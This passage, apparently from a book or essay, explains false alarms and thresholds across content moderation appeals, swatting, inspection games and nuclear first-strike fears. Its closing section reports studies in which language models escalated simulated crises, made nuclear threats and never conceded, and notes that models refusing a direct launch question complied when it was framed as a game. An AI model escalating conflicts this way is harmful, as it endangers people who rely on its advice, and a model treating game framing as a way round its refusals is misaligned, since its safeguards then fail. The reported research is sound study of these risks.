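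That figure is a poor measure of error. If the rights holder doesn't respond to a dispute within 30 days, the claim expires and the uploader wins. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 29 claims in which rights holders accepted 8 disputes and let the other 21 claims expire. Some of the expired claims may have been valid. On the other hand, an uploader who earns almost nothing from a video has little reason to dispute a wrong claim.

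Arnórsson and colleagues also tested Content ID directly. They uploaded blank videos with music whose legal status they knew, and kept the videos private. The results come from a preliminary draft:

| Music in the video | Videos | Received a claim | Received no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted recordings | 4,000 | 2,186 (55%) | 1,814 (45%) |
| Old classical music in freely licensed recordings | 790 | 359 (45%) | 431 (55%) |

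YouTube's rules don't allow claims on any of the music in the second row. On these two samples, the hit rate was 55% and the false-alarm rate was 45%, so a claim had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

Content ID identified the right piece of music in 98% of its claims on the copyrighted recordings and 93% of its claims on the classical ones. But it matched the classical performances to the wrong recording. For example, it might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's 2010 recording and assign the claim to that recording's owner. YouTube also doesn't ask rights holders when a copyright expires, so claims can continue after it has expired.

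Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from the major labels but only about half of other recordings. Many of the missing claims are not software errors, because some small labels have no access to the system and some choose not to use it.

The 45% false-alarm rate can't be applied to YouTube as a whole because most uploads are not classical music. Many orchestras have recorded the same old pieces, which makes confusion between recordings unusually likely.

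### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a month, and 10% of the removals are mistakes. Of the 100,000 wronged users, 4% appeal, and 75% of those who appeal win. For simplicity, nobody else appeals. The platform would report an appeal rate of 0.4% and say that it had restored 0.3% of the posts it removed. The true error rate is 33 times that. A second platform that makes a tenth as many mistakes could publish the same report:

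| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mistaken removals | 100,000 (10%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Share of wronged users who appeal | 4% | 40% |
| Appeals | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Posts restored, if 75% of appeals succeed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **Reported appeal rate** | **0.4%** | **0.4%** |
| **Reported share of removals reversed** | **0.3%** | **0.3%** |

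The share of removals that a platform reverses is the error rate times the share of wronged users who appeal times the share of those who win. In another case of verification bias, the platform can't calculate the error rate from its reversals because it doesn't know how many wronged users didn't appeal.

The success rate of appeals overstates how often removals are wrong. Here 75% of appeals succeed, but only 10% or 1% of removals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

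Users may leave a removal unchallenged because they don't notice it, expect nobody to read an appeal, or fear making things worse. An uploader who keeps contesting a Content ID claim risks a formal removal request and a strike against the channel. Platforms can also penalise people for appealing too often. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, by Maynard, analyses the reports that very large platforms filed in the European Union for the second half of 2025. The reports listed about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", 92% of them by YouTube. That was twice as many as for repeatedly posting plainly illegal content. Some of the suspended users were probably flooding the system, but penalties on that scale may also discourage users with a good case.

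A platform can avoid the problem by rechecking a random sample of everything it removes, whether or not anybody appealed.

### Meta's removals and account bans

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates its errors by having reviewers look again at a sample of removed posts and decide whether each one broke the rules. Sometimes two people judge the same post, and a third decides if they disagree.

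In January 2025, Meta announced that one or two in every ten of its removals the previous month might have been mistakes, at a time when it was removing millions of posts a day. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), that estimate left out large spam attacks. For less serious violations, the company began to rely more on users' reports and less on its own searches. Its precision has since risen:

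| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 80% to 90% (Meta as a whole) | 80% to 90% (Meta as a whole) |
| July to September 2025 | Over 90% | Over 87% |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and the middle row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The 2025 report also gives a more flattering figure for the same mistakes, fewer than one in every 1,000 posts published. Both figures can be right because Meta removes less than 1% of what people publish. Someone whose post was removed needs the middle row's figure, which puts the chance of a mistake at about one in ten. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram that quarter.

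A platform can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta's estimates of how much rule-breaking material people still see stayed about the same for most kinds of content, which suggests that Meta did not improve its precision mainly in this way. Violent and graphic content did become more common in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. Quarterly averages can also hide brief spikes in errors. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

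Meta's precision figure describes posts, so it doesn't show how often the company bans the wrong person. Tens of thousands of people complained of wrongful bans in 2025. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Many were accused of child sexual exploitation. Instagram banned one of them, a former teacher from London, in May. A human moderator reportedly checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account in late July with an apology, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about him.

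The complaints continued in 2026, when a petition for human review of appeals passed 60,000 signatures. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) cites a New York Times report on Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and rejected her appeal a week later.

Petitions can't establish an error rate, since some of the people who sign may have broken the rules. Meta has denied that there is a wider problem. It says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and find 10% more violations, and that older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If human staff got 10 in every 100 removals wrong, the new tools would get 8.7 wrong, which is an improvement but would still leave millions of mistakes.

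### Reversals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users the right to complain to the platform and then to an independent body. Platforms that disclosed the results decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed 39.1% of them at least in part, by Maynard's count. The share varied widely:

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
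|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show that TikTok makes more mistakes than YouTube. TikTok's users may complain only when they have a good case, or its reviewers may be more willing to change their minds. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower share for the law's first two years, 30% of 165 million appeals.

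The DSA also requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated moderation, but the reports are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found faults in the data from each of the eight largest social media platforms. Some had submitted conflicting information to the EU's two reporting systems.

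Independent bodies seem to find far more errors. Maynard reports that they ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided in the same six months. However, many such rulings are defaults. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre ruled for the user in 88% of them, but 72% of all its decisions were default rulings for the user, made automatically because the platform had not sent the disputed content.

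When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up, so platforms were making both kinds of error. It overturned 35% of account suspensions, out of fewer than 150 cases.

### Putting a mistake right

People can't contest a decision properly without knowing the reason for it. Users who spoke to the BBC never learned which post had supposedly broken the rules. When a platform removes a post or bans an account, it should tell the user which post and rule were involved, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal.

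Somebody who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. If similar software both bans a user and reviews the ban, it is likely to repeat its own error, which is a common-cause failure. The DSA therefore doesn't allow platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. But a human reviewer who sees the same evidence may also repeat the error, as probably happened to the London teacher, so the reviewer needs new evidence. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. A reviewer could discover the hack from the login records or by asking her, but not from the posts.

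In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not appear to let users submit explanations or evidence. Breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA) can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026).

The time limit for deciding an appeal should depend on how quickly the harm grows. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which may be tolerable for one old photograph but could ruin a shop that sells through Instagram. Meta took about an hour to recognise its mistake about the No Kings account, and even that was long for a group in the middle of a demonstration.

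Missing a deadline should also have a consequence. A Content ID claim ends if the rights holder doesn't respond to a dispute within 30 days. Appeals Centre Europe can rule in the user's favor if the platform doesn't respond to it within 30 days, but its decisions aren't binding, so the account may stay closed.

A platform can't restore content it has permanently deleted. Meta warned Hanson in its reply that it would permanently delete all her information. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain, so platforms should keep the contents of a closed account for at least that long, and until any appeal has ended. When a platform restores a post or account, it should also remove the strike from the user's record and stop the software from acting again on the same evidence.

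Compensation is simplest when someone has already set the money aside. YouTube, for example, holds the advertising income from a disputed video and pays it to whoever wins the dispute. The DSA lets users claim compensation for damage a platform causes by breaking the law, but a mistaken ban may be legal. A fixed payment for each wrongful ban of a business account would cover part of the loss and give the platform a reason to consider the harm to innocent users when it sets its thresholds.

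After reversing a wrongful removal, the platform should correct whatever caused it. Suppose one wrong entry in a reference list leads to the removal of 10,000 lawful videos. If uploaders appeal 4% of the removals and win 75% of those appeals, only 300 videos are restored. If the first successful appeal leads staff to that entry, they can delete it and restore all 10,000 videos, including those whose uploaders never appealed. Platforms should therefore record which rule or entry caused each removal and, whenever an appeal succeeds, look for other removals with the same cause.

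### Removing first or reviewing first

Posts spread quickly, which some people cite as a reason to remove suspicious material before anyone reviews it. This speed raises both *B* and *F*, so it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to remove a post before review. Suppose a post gets 80% of its views on the first day, and a review takes a day. Leaving a harmful post up during the review lets 80% of the harm happen, while taking a lawful post down for that day loses it 80% of its audience.

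The case for removing first is strongest for copies of known child abuse images, because the match is reliable, people almost never have a lawful reason to post the images, and every further viewing harms the child. Videos made by terrorists also spread fast and may inspire imitators, but journalists and researchers sometimes publish the same footage to document an attack, so a match alone is weaker evidence that a post should be removed.

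Leaving flagged material up until someone reviews it is easier to defend for parody, criticism, news and political speech, where much of what software flags is lawful and a post may lose its value within days. It also suits most copyright disputes, because the platform can hold the advertising income in the meantime. A platform can also put a warning screen over a post or stop recommending it instead of removing it.

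Closing an account requires stronger evidence than removing a post, because it also removes all the lawful content the person has published and cuts them off from their contacts. One man Facebook banned for 12 days relied on its private groups for support with advanced lung cancer.

### How the law divides the risk

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a platform from paying damages for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. If the uploader formally objects, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues. The law encourages removal because a platform that ignores a valid notice may have to pay damages, while one that removes a lawful video usually loses very little. Of the 10,698 YouTube Content ID claims that reached the formal objection stage in 2025, fewer than 1% led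 to a lawsuit.

European copyright law requires large sharing platforms to make best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down this duty as a threat to free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court accepted that platforms would in practice need upload filters and that these restrict expression, but it upheld the law because of its safeguards. The court said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. It also said that the law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to independently assess whether it was illegal.

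The judgment did not set an acceptable false-alarm rate. Filters can't reliably recognise parody or quotation, so the safest reading is that they may block an obvious copy, such as a complete film, but should leave doubtful cases up until a person has reviewed them.

A 2021 EU regulation lets national authorities order a platform to remove specific terrorist content within one hour. The platform has too little time to investigate, so avoiding a false alarm depends mainly on the authority that issues the order. The regulation exempts material published for journalism, education, art or research. Both the platform and the person who posted the material can challenge the order in court, and the platform must keep the removed material for six months so that it can restore it if a court cancels the order.

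In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own rules rather than the law, according to the European Commission. A lawful post can break those rules, and Appeals Centre Europe judges removals by the same rules. A user whose lawful post breaks a badly written rule may therefore lose every appeal unless the rule is changed.

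## Allowing for opponents who exploit or fear the system

The calculations so far use a fixed rate of threats. In the login example, 10 logins in 100,000 are malicious whatever the service does. But people react to a system that acts on warnings. Some trigger it deliberately to hurt somebody else, attackers strike more often when nobody is checking, and a rival who fears the system's response may attack first. A threshold based on how people behaved before they reacted to the system can then be badly wrong.

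### Hoax emergency calls

In a swatting call, somebody reports an invented shooting, bomb or hostage-taking so that armed police rush to an innocent person's address. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) describes a survey of 766 people in emergency communications. Of these, 641 had dealt with at least one such call in the past year, and 68 with more than ten. Another 60 couldn't give a number because their centres didn't track the calls.

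The survey also recorded 262 encounters with AI-generated voices. This figure is uncertain because call-takers identified the voices by a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing. They would miss a convincing fake and might mistake a real caller on a bad line for an AI. False caller ID was a more common problem, mentioned by 549 respondents.

Synthetic voices let one person make many calls without revealing their own voice. In 2023 Vice reported on an online account that sold hoax calls made this way. A US court later sentenced the California teenager who ran it to four years in prison for making more than 375 hoax calls.

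The person who reports a false threat to the police may also believe it. In November 2025 a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, got a call from her mother's number. The caller said somebody was threatening her mother with a gun, and the woman heard a voice like her mother's in the background. According to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025), officers tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it move and stopped a car, but there had been no kidnapping. The phone's movement seemed to confirm the story, but it also fit an ordinary drive home.

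Hoaxers can push the precision of emergency calls as low as they like. If a police force gets one real report of a school shooting and nine hoaxes, only 10% of the reports are true. The police still have to go, because many people could die if they ignored the real one. They can decide separately whether to enter with guns drawn. During the few minutes it takes them to drive there, a dispatcher can find out more by phoning the school on a number the centre already has.

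The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends arranging such contacts in advance and training call-takers to ask for details that a distant caller is unlikely to know. It also wants centres to share records. In February 2026 a caller claimed to have shot his wife at the home of a gaming company's employee, who had been a target before. A police department in another state received a similar call from the same number. But 277 respondents said no central or outside body tracks their centre's hoax calls.

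A history of hoaxes at an address should make officers more careful when they arrive, but it shouldn't keep them away. Otherwise an attacker could make several hoax calls so that the police ignore a later, real emergency.

### False copyright notices and forged traffic

Online platforms have a legal incentive to remove material quickly after a copyright notice, which makes false notices useful for extortion. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, of Nebraska, alleging that he had filed false notices against people who made videos about the game Minecraft and demanded money to withdraw the notices. Brady settled for $25,000 and apologised.

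YouTube also suspected Brady of using the notices to obtain a victim's home address for a swatting call. An uploader who formally objects to a notice must give a name and address, which the platform passes to the sender. So a procedure meant to correct false alarms can expose the victim to further harm. Platforms can reduce this risk by verifying the sender's identity before passing on an address.

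They can also track how often each sender's notices are wrong, and have a person review notices from senders with a poor record. US law makes anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for damages, but this deters only senders whom the victim can identify and afford to sue.

Attackers can make a network defence block the wrong party too, by putting a false return address on the data they send. In October 2024 somebody sent connection requests that seemed to come from servers in Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations. Automated systems classified the requests as an attack and sent complaints to the companies hosting those servers, and some of the companies took servers offline. Researchers helped find the source, and the forged traffic stopped in early November.

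The best defence against forged addresses is to wait for a two-way exchange before blocking an address. Replies go to the address's real owner, so a forger who never sees them usually can't complete the exchange. Network operators can also discard outgoing packets whose return addresses don't belong to their network. A defender who has to act before an exchange is complete can keep the block short to limit the harm to an innocent owner.

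A sign that anybody can easily fake is weak evidence once somebody has a reason to fake it. A likelihood ratio measured when nobody was faking it will then be far too high.

### How checking changes the number of attacks

Attackers also watch how closely a defender checks. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models this as the inspection game.

Suppose checking a payment costs a bank 1 unit and stops a loss of 50 if the payment is fraudulent. If fewer than 2% of payments are fraudulent, checks cost more than they save, so the bank stops checking and fraud increases. If more than 2% are, the bank checks everything and the fraudsters give up. Neither situation lasts. The game has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, only when both act at random with these probabilities:

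attack rate = cost of a check ÷ loss that a check stops

checking rate = attacker's gain if unchecked ÷ (attacker's gain if unchecked + attacker's loss if caught)

If a fraudster gains 10 when unchecked and loses 40 when caught, the bank checks 20% of payments and 2% are fraudulent. Because *F* is 1 and *B* is 49, the bank's action threshold for a check is also 2%. Fraudsters increase their attacks until the base rate reaches this threshold.

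Harsher penalties have a surprising effect:

| Fraudster's loss if caught | Payments checked | Payments that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 2% |
| 90 | 10% | 2% |
| 990 | 1% | 2% |

A harsher penalty discourages fraud at first, but then the bank finds less fraud and checks less often, until fraud pays again. Cheaper checks do reduce fraud. If a check cost 0.5 instead of 1, the attack rate would fall to 1%.

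*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this with 196 people. Some could steal 5 points from another player, and others could spend 5 points to check on them and earn 10 for catching a thief. The theory predicted that raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 would cut checks from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. In the experiment both fell, and the penalty seemed to affect thefts more than checks.

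In a later experiment, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) changed the inspectors' rewards instead. Higher rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more checks, which the theory does not predict. People apparently respond to their own payoffs as well as to their opponents'. Professional criminals may calculate more carefully than volunteers in a laboratory, so a bank shouldn't rely on penalties alone.

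In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) model citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating what to do. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles until, in a finite population, chance eliminates one of the strategies. Crime is more likely to disappear when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and penalties in between are the least effective. However, nobody in the model tries a strategy that has died out, while a real fraudster will if it pays.

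### Committing to random checks

A defender can escape the paradox by committing to a checking rate. Suppose a fraudster gains 10 from an undetected attack and loses 40 if caught. If the bank always checks a random 21% of payments, an attack loses the fraudster 0.5 on average, so a fraudster who knows the rate and calculates correctly will stop. The checks cost the bank 210 units per 1,000 payments, compared with 1,000 for checks and fraud together at the equilibrium without a commitment. Harsher penalties help once the bank has committed, because it needs to check only 11% of payments if a caught fraudster loses 90.

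*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of checks to spread over time. It shows that if the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the other player obeys the rules as long as any checks remain.

The commitment is hard to keep. Once fraud stops, every check finds nothing, and a manager will be tempted to cancel the programme. Software makes the commitment more believable because it can keep selecting 21% of payments after people have lost interest. The bank should publish the rate but keep secret which payments it will check. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) models this difference for networks, where an attacker who can see the defender's exact setup picks the route where detection is least likely.

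If staff investigate only the cases a detector flags, an attacker's chance of getting caught is the detector's hit rate. If an attacker gains 10 by succeeding and loses 40 when caught, a hit rate above 20% is enough to deter attacks, and CrowdStrike's detector reached 52% at its middle threshold. But a hacker abroad may lose only a stolen account. If that loss is 2, the hit rate must be above 83% to deter attacks, and the detector didn't reach that even at its lowest threshold.

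### Thresholds that attackers can learn

An attacker who learns a fixed threshold can stay just below it. If a bank phones the customer about every payment above $5,000, a thief will send $4,999. If the bank instead draws a new threshold at random between $0 and $10,000 for each payment, $4,999 has only about a 50% chance of getting through, and the thief gets at most $2,500 on average, whatever amount he chooses. If honest payments are spread evenly up to $10,000, the bank makes as many calls as before.

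Research on intrusion detection supports randomizing the alarm threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) reviews a study that found random thresholds may force attackers to use less efficient attacks. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) applies random thresholds to industrial sensors. The defender periodically draws a new threshold, weighing false alarms against the damage from attacks too small to set off the alarm.

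Attackers can also imitate harmless activity. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) studies a defender who must tell a spy from a spammer by counting attacks on a file server. The spammer mainly attacks the mail server and only occasionally the file server. At equilibrium, the spy's number of attacks follows the same distribution as the spammer's, cut off at one end. Every count in the remaining range has the same likelihood ratio, so a higher count there is no more suspicious than a lower one. The defender chooses at random among several thresholds, some very high.

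It is less clear whether a company should use game theory to set its detector. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compared game theory with the ordinary threshold rule, which takes the attack rate as given. The threshold rule often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and the game-theory settings usually cost the company less. But game theory requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, which are hard to obtain, while the threshold rule needs only the attack rate. When the two methods gave similar settings, the threshold rule cost the same or less.

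A practical compromise is to start with the threshold rule, remeasure the attack rate after every change, and add some random checks. If attacks cluster just below the threshold, attackers have probably learned it.

### When each side fears a first strike

In the inspection game only one side attacks, but two armed rivals may each attack because they fear the other will. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Schelling (1980; first published in 1960), illustrates this with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot in case the other is about to.

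Suppose two countries each have to decide whether to strike or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. Otherwise, a country's losses are as follows:

| | The other country waits | The other country strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This country waits** | 0 | *b* = 100 |
| **This country strikes** | *a* = 50 | *c* = 90 |

If the probability that the other country will strike is *p*, waiting loses *p* × *b* on average, and striking loses (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *c*. Striking is therefore better when:

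*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is the usual threshold rule, with *F* equal to *a* and *B* equal to *b* − *c*. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 50 ÷ 60, or 83%. If a first strike would destroy most of the other country's weapons, *a* might be only 5, and the threshold would fall to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Neither country wants a war in either case, but in the second case a doubtful warning could be enough to start one.

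Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk" and used it to judge proposals for new weapons. One plan was to put medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would do a lot of damage if the United States struck first. Soviet leaders would then have had more reason to expect an American attack and would have needed to be less certain of one before striking first.

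Schelling showed that fear doesn't keep growing between two calculating sides that know each other's basic probability of an irrational or accidental attack, even though each side fears the other's fear. In his example, that probability has to reach 50% before striking makes sense. Both sides wait if it is 20% on each side, both attack at once if it is above 50% on even one side, and no intermediate outcome occurs.

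Fear builds up between two sides when it makes mistakes more likely. A side that feels threatened may lower the threshold of its warning system to avoid missing an attack. This makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which puts the other side in more danger, so that side lowers its own threshold too. Schelling found that this process either settles at a higher risk for both sides or runs out of control, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

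### How automated systems alarm each other

If both sides respond automatically, a false alarm on one side becomes a real warning sign on the other:

1. A fault makes country A's software report an attack, and the software orders bomber crews to start their engines.
2. Country B's satellites correctly detect the activity, and its software puts missile crews on alert.
3. Country A's sensors detect the missile crews' preparations, and its software counts them as confirmation of the first alarm.

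Country A now seems to have two independent sources, but its own fault caused both. This common-cause failure involves the opponent's reaction, so better sensors wouldn't prevent it. The software would have to record what its own side had just done and discount any reaction to it.

Suppose each system has a 1% chance per month of raising its alert level because of a malfunction, and reacts to half of the other's alerts by raising its own. Each system's chance of an alert rises to about 2% a month. If each reacts to 90% of the other's alerts, it rises to about 10%. If each reacts to all of them, the first alert leads the two systems to keep triggering each other indefinitely.

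Even stronger reactions between two booksellers' pricing programs drove up the price of a biology book on Amazon in 2011. One program set its seller's price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its seller's price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, and one passed $23 million before anybody noticed. Testing either program alone would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

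### Making it safe to wait

The most reliable remedy is to have forces that can survive a first strike. If country B's missiles are on submarines, country A gains little by striking first, even when an attack is coming. In the example, raising *c* from 90 to 98 lifts the threshold from 83% to 96%. If *c* equals *b*, the threshold is 100%. Ellsberg recommended submarines and hardened missile sites for this reason, provided they did not greatly improve a country's ability to strike first.

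A country can benefit when its rival's forces become harder to destroy. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them. By the same logic, a rich country might pay to improve its rival's warning system, though Schelling cautions that some improvements would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

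Direct communication helps most before an alarm. A country that announces a missile test gives its rival an innocent explanation in advance, as long as the notice reaches the people watching the radar. During an alarm, a phone call is weaker evidence, because a country that was attacking would also deny it. The caller should offer something the other side can check, such as an order for bombers to return to base. A call can also expose a third party trying to provoke a war between the two countries, a danger that Schelling mentions.

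Both sides could also agree to wait before responding to an alarm. Suppose the delay lets staff recognise four out of five false alarms before anyone acts, and four out of five harmless reactions by the other side. In the example with a 2% monthly chance of an alert, the 1% from false alarms falls to 0.2%, and the share of alerts that cause a reaction falls from half to a tenth. The monthly chance of an alert then falls from 2% to about 0.22%, roughly a ninth of what it was.

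Neither side can see whether the other is keeping the agreement. Schelling points out that a warning system's sensitivity depends partly on how long people will wait to be sure, which inspectors can't observe. A country whose weapons could be destroyed in a first strike would take a serious risk by waiting. The delay therefore works best when both sides already have forces that would survive a first strike, because each can then wait even if the other doesn't.

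### War games with AI

Several researchers have tested how language models behave in international crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, including, in rare cases, by using nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive.

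Newer models also make threats readily. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), all the models made nuclear threats in simulated crises. Fewer used tactical nuclear weapons, and full nuclear war was rare. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing, and those that de-escalated did so only by becoming less aggressive. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose actions just short of full nuclear war, and random escalation built into the simulation turned those actions into full nuclear war. A model that goes this close to full nuclear war leaves no margin for accidents or for an opponent's false alarm.

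Small changes to a test may affect the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis and changed only the language of the prompt. Its full title includes the advice to try asking in Japanese. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the decision was a move in an academic game. Their choices in the game therefore don't show what they would advise a government. The rules also made launching unusually attractive, because only one country had nuclear weapons and it could win by using them, without retaliation.

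*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. For studying automated warning, though, it would be more useful to give two AI systems unreliable sensors and let each see the other's preparations. Researchers could then add false alarms at a known rate, count how many lead to a strike, and repeat the test with a delay or a direct line between the two sides.
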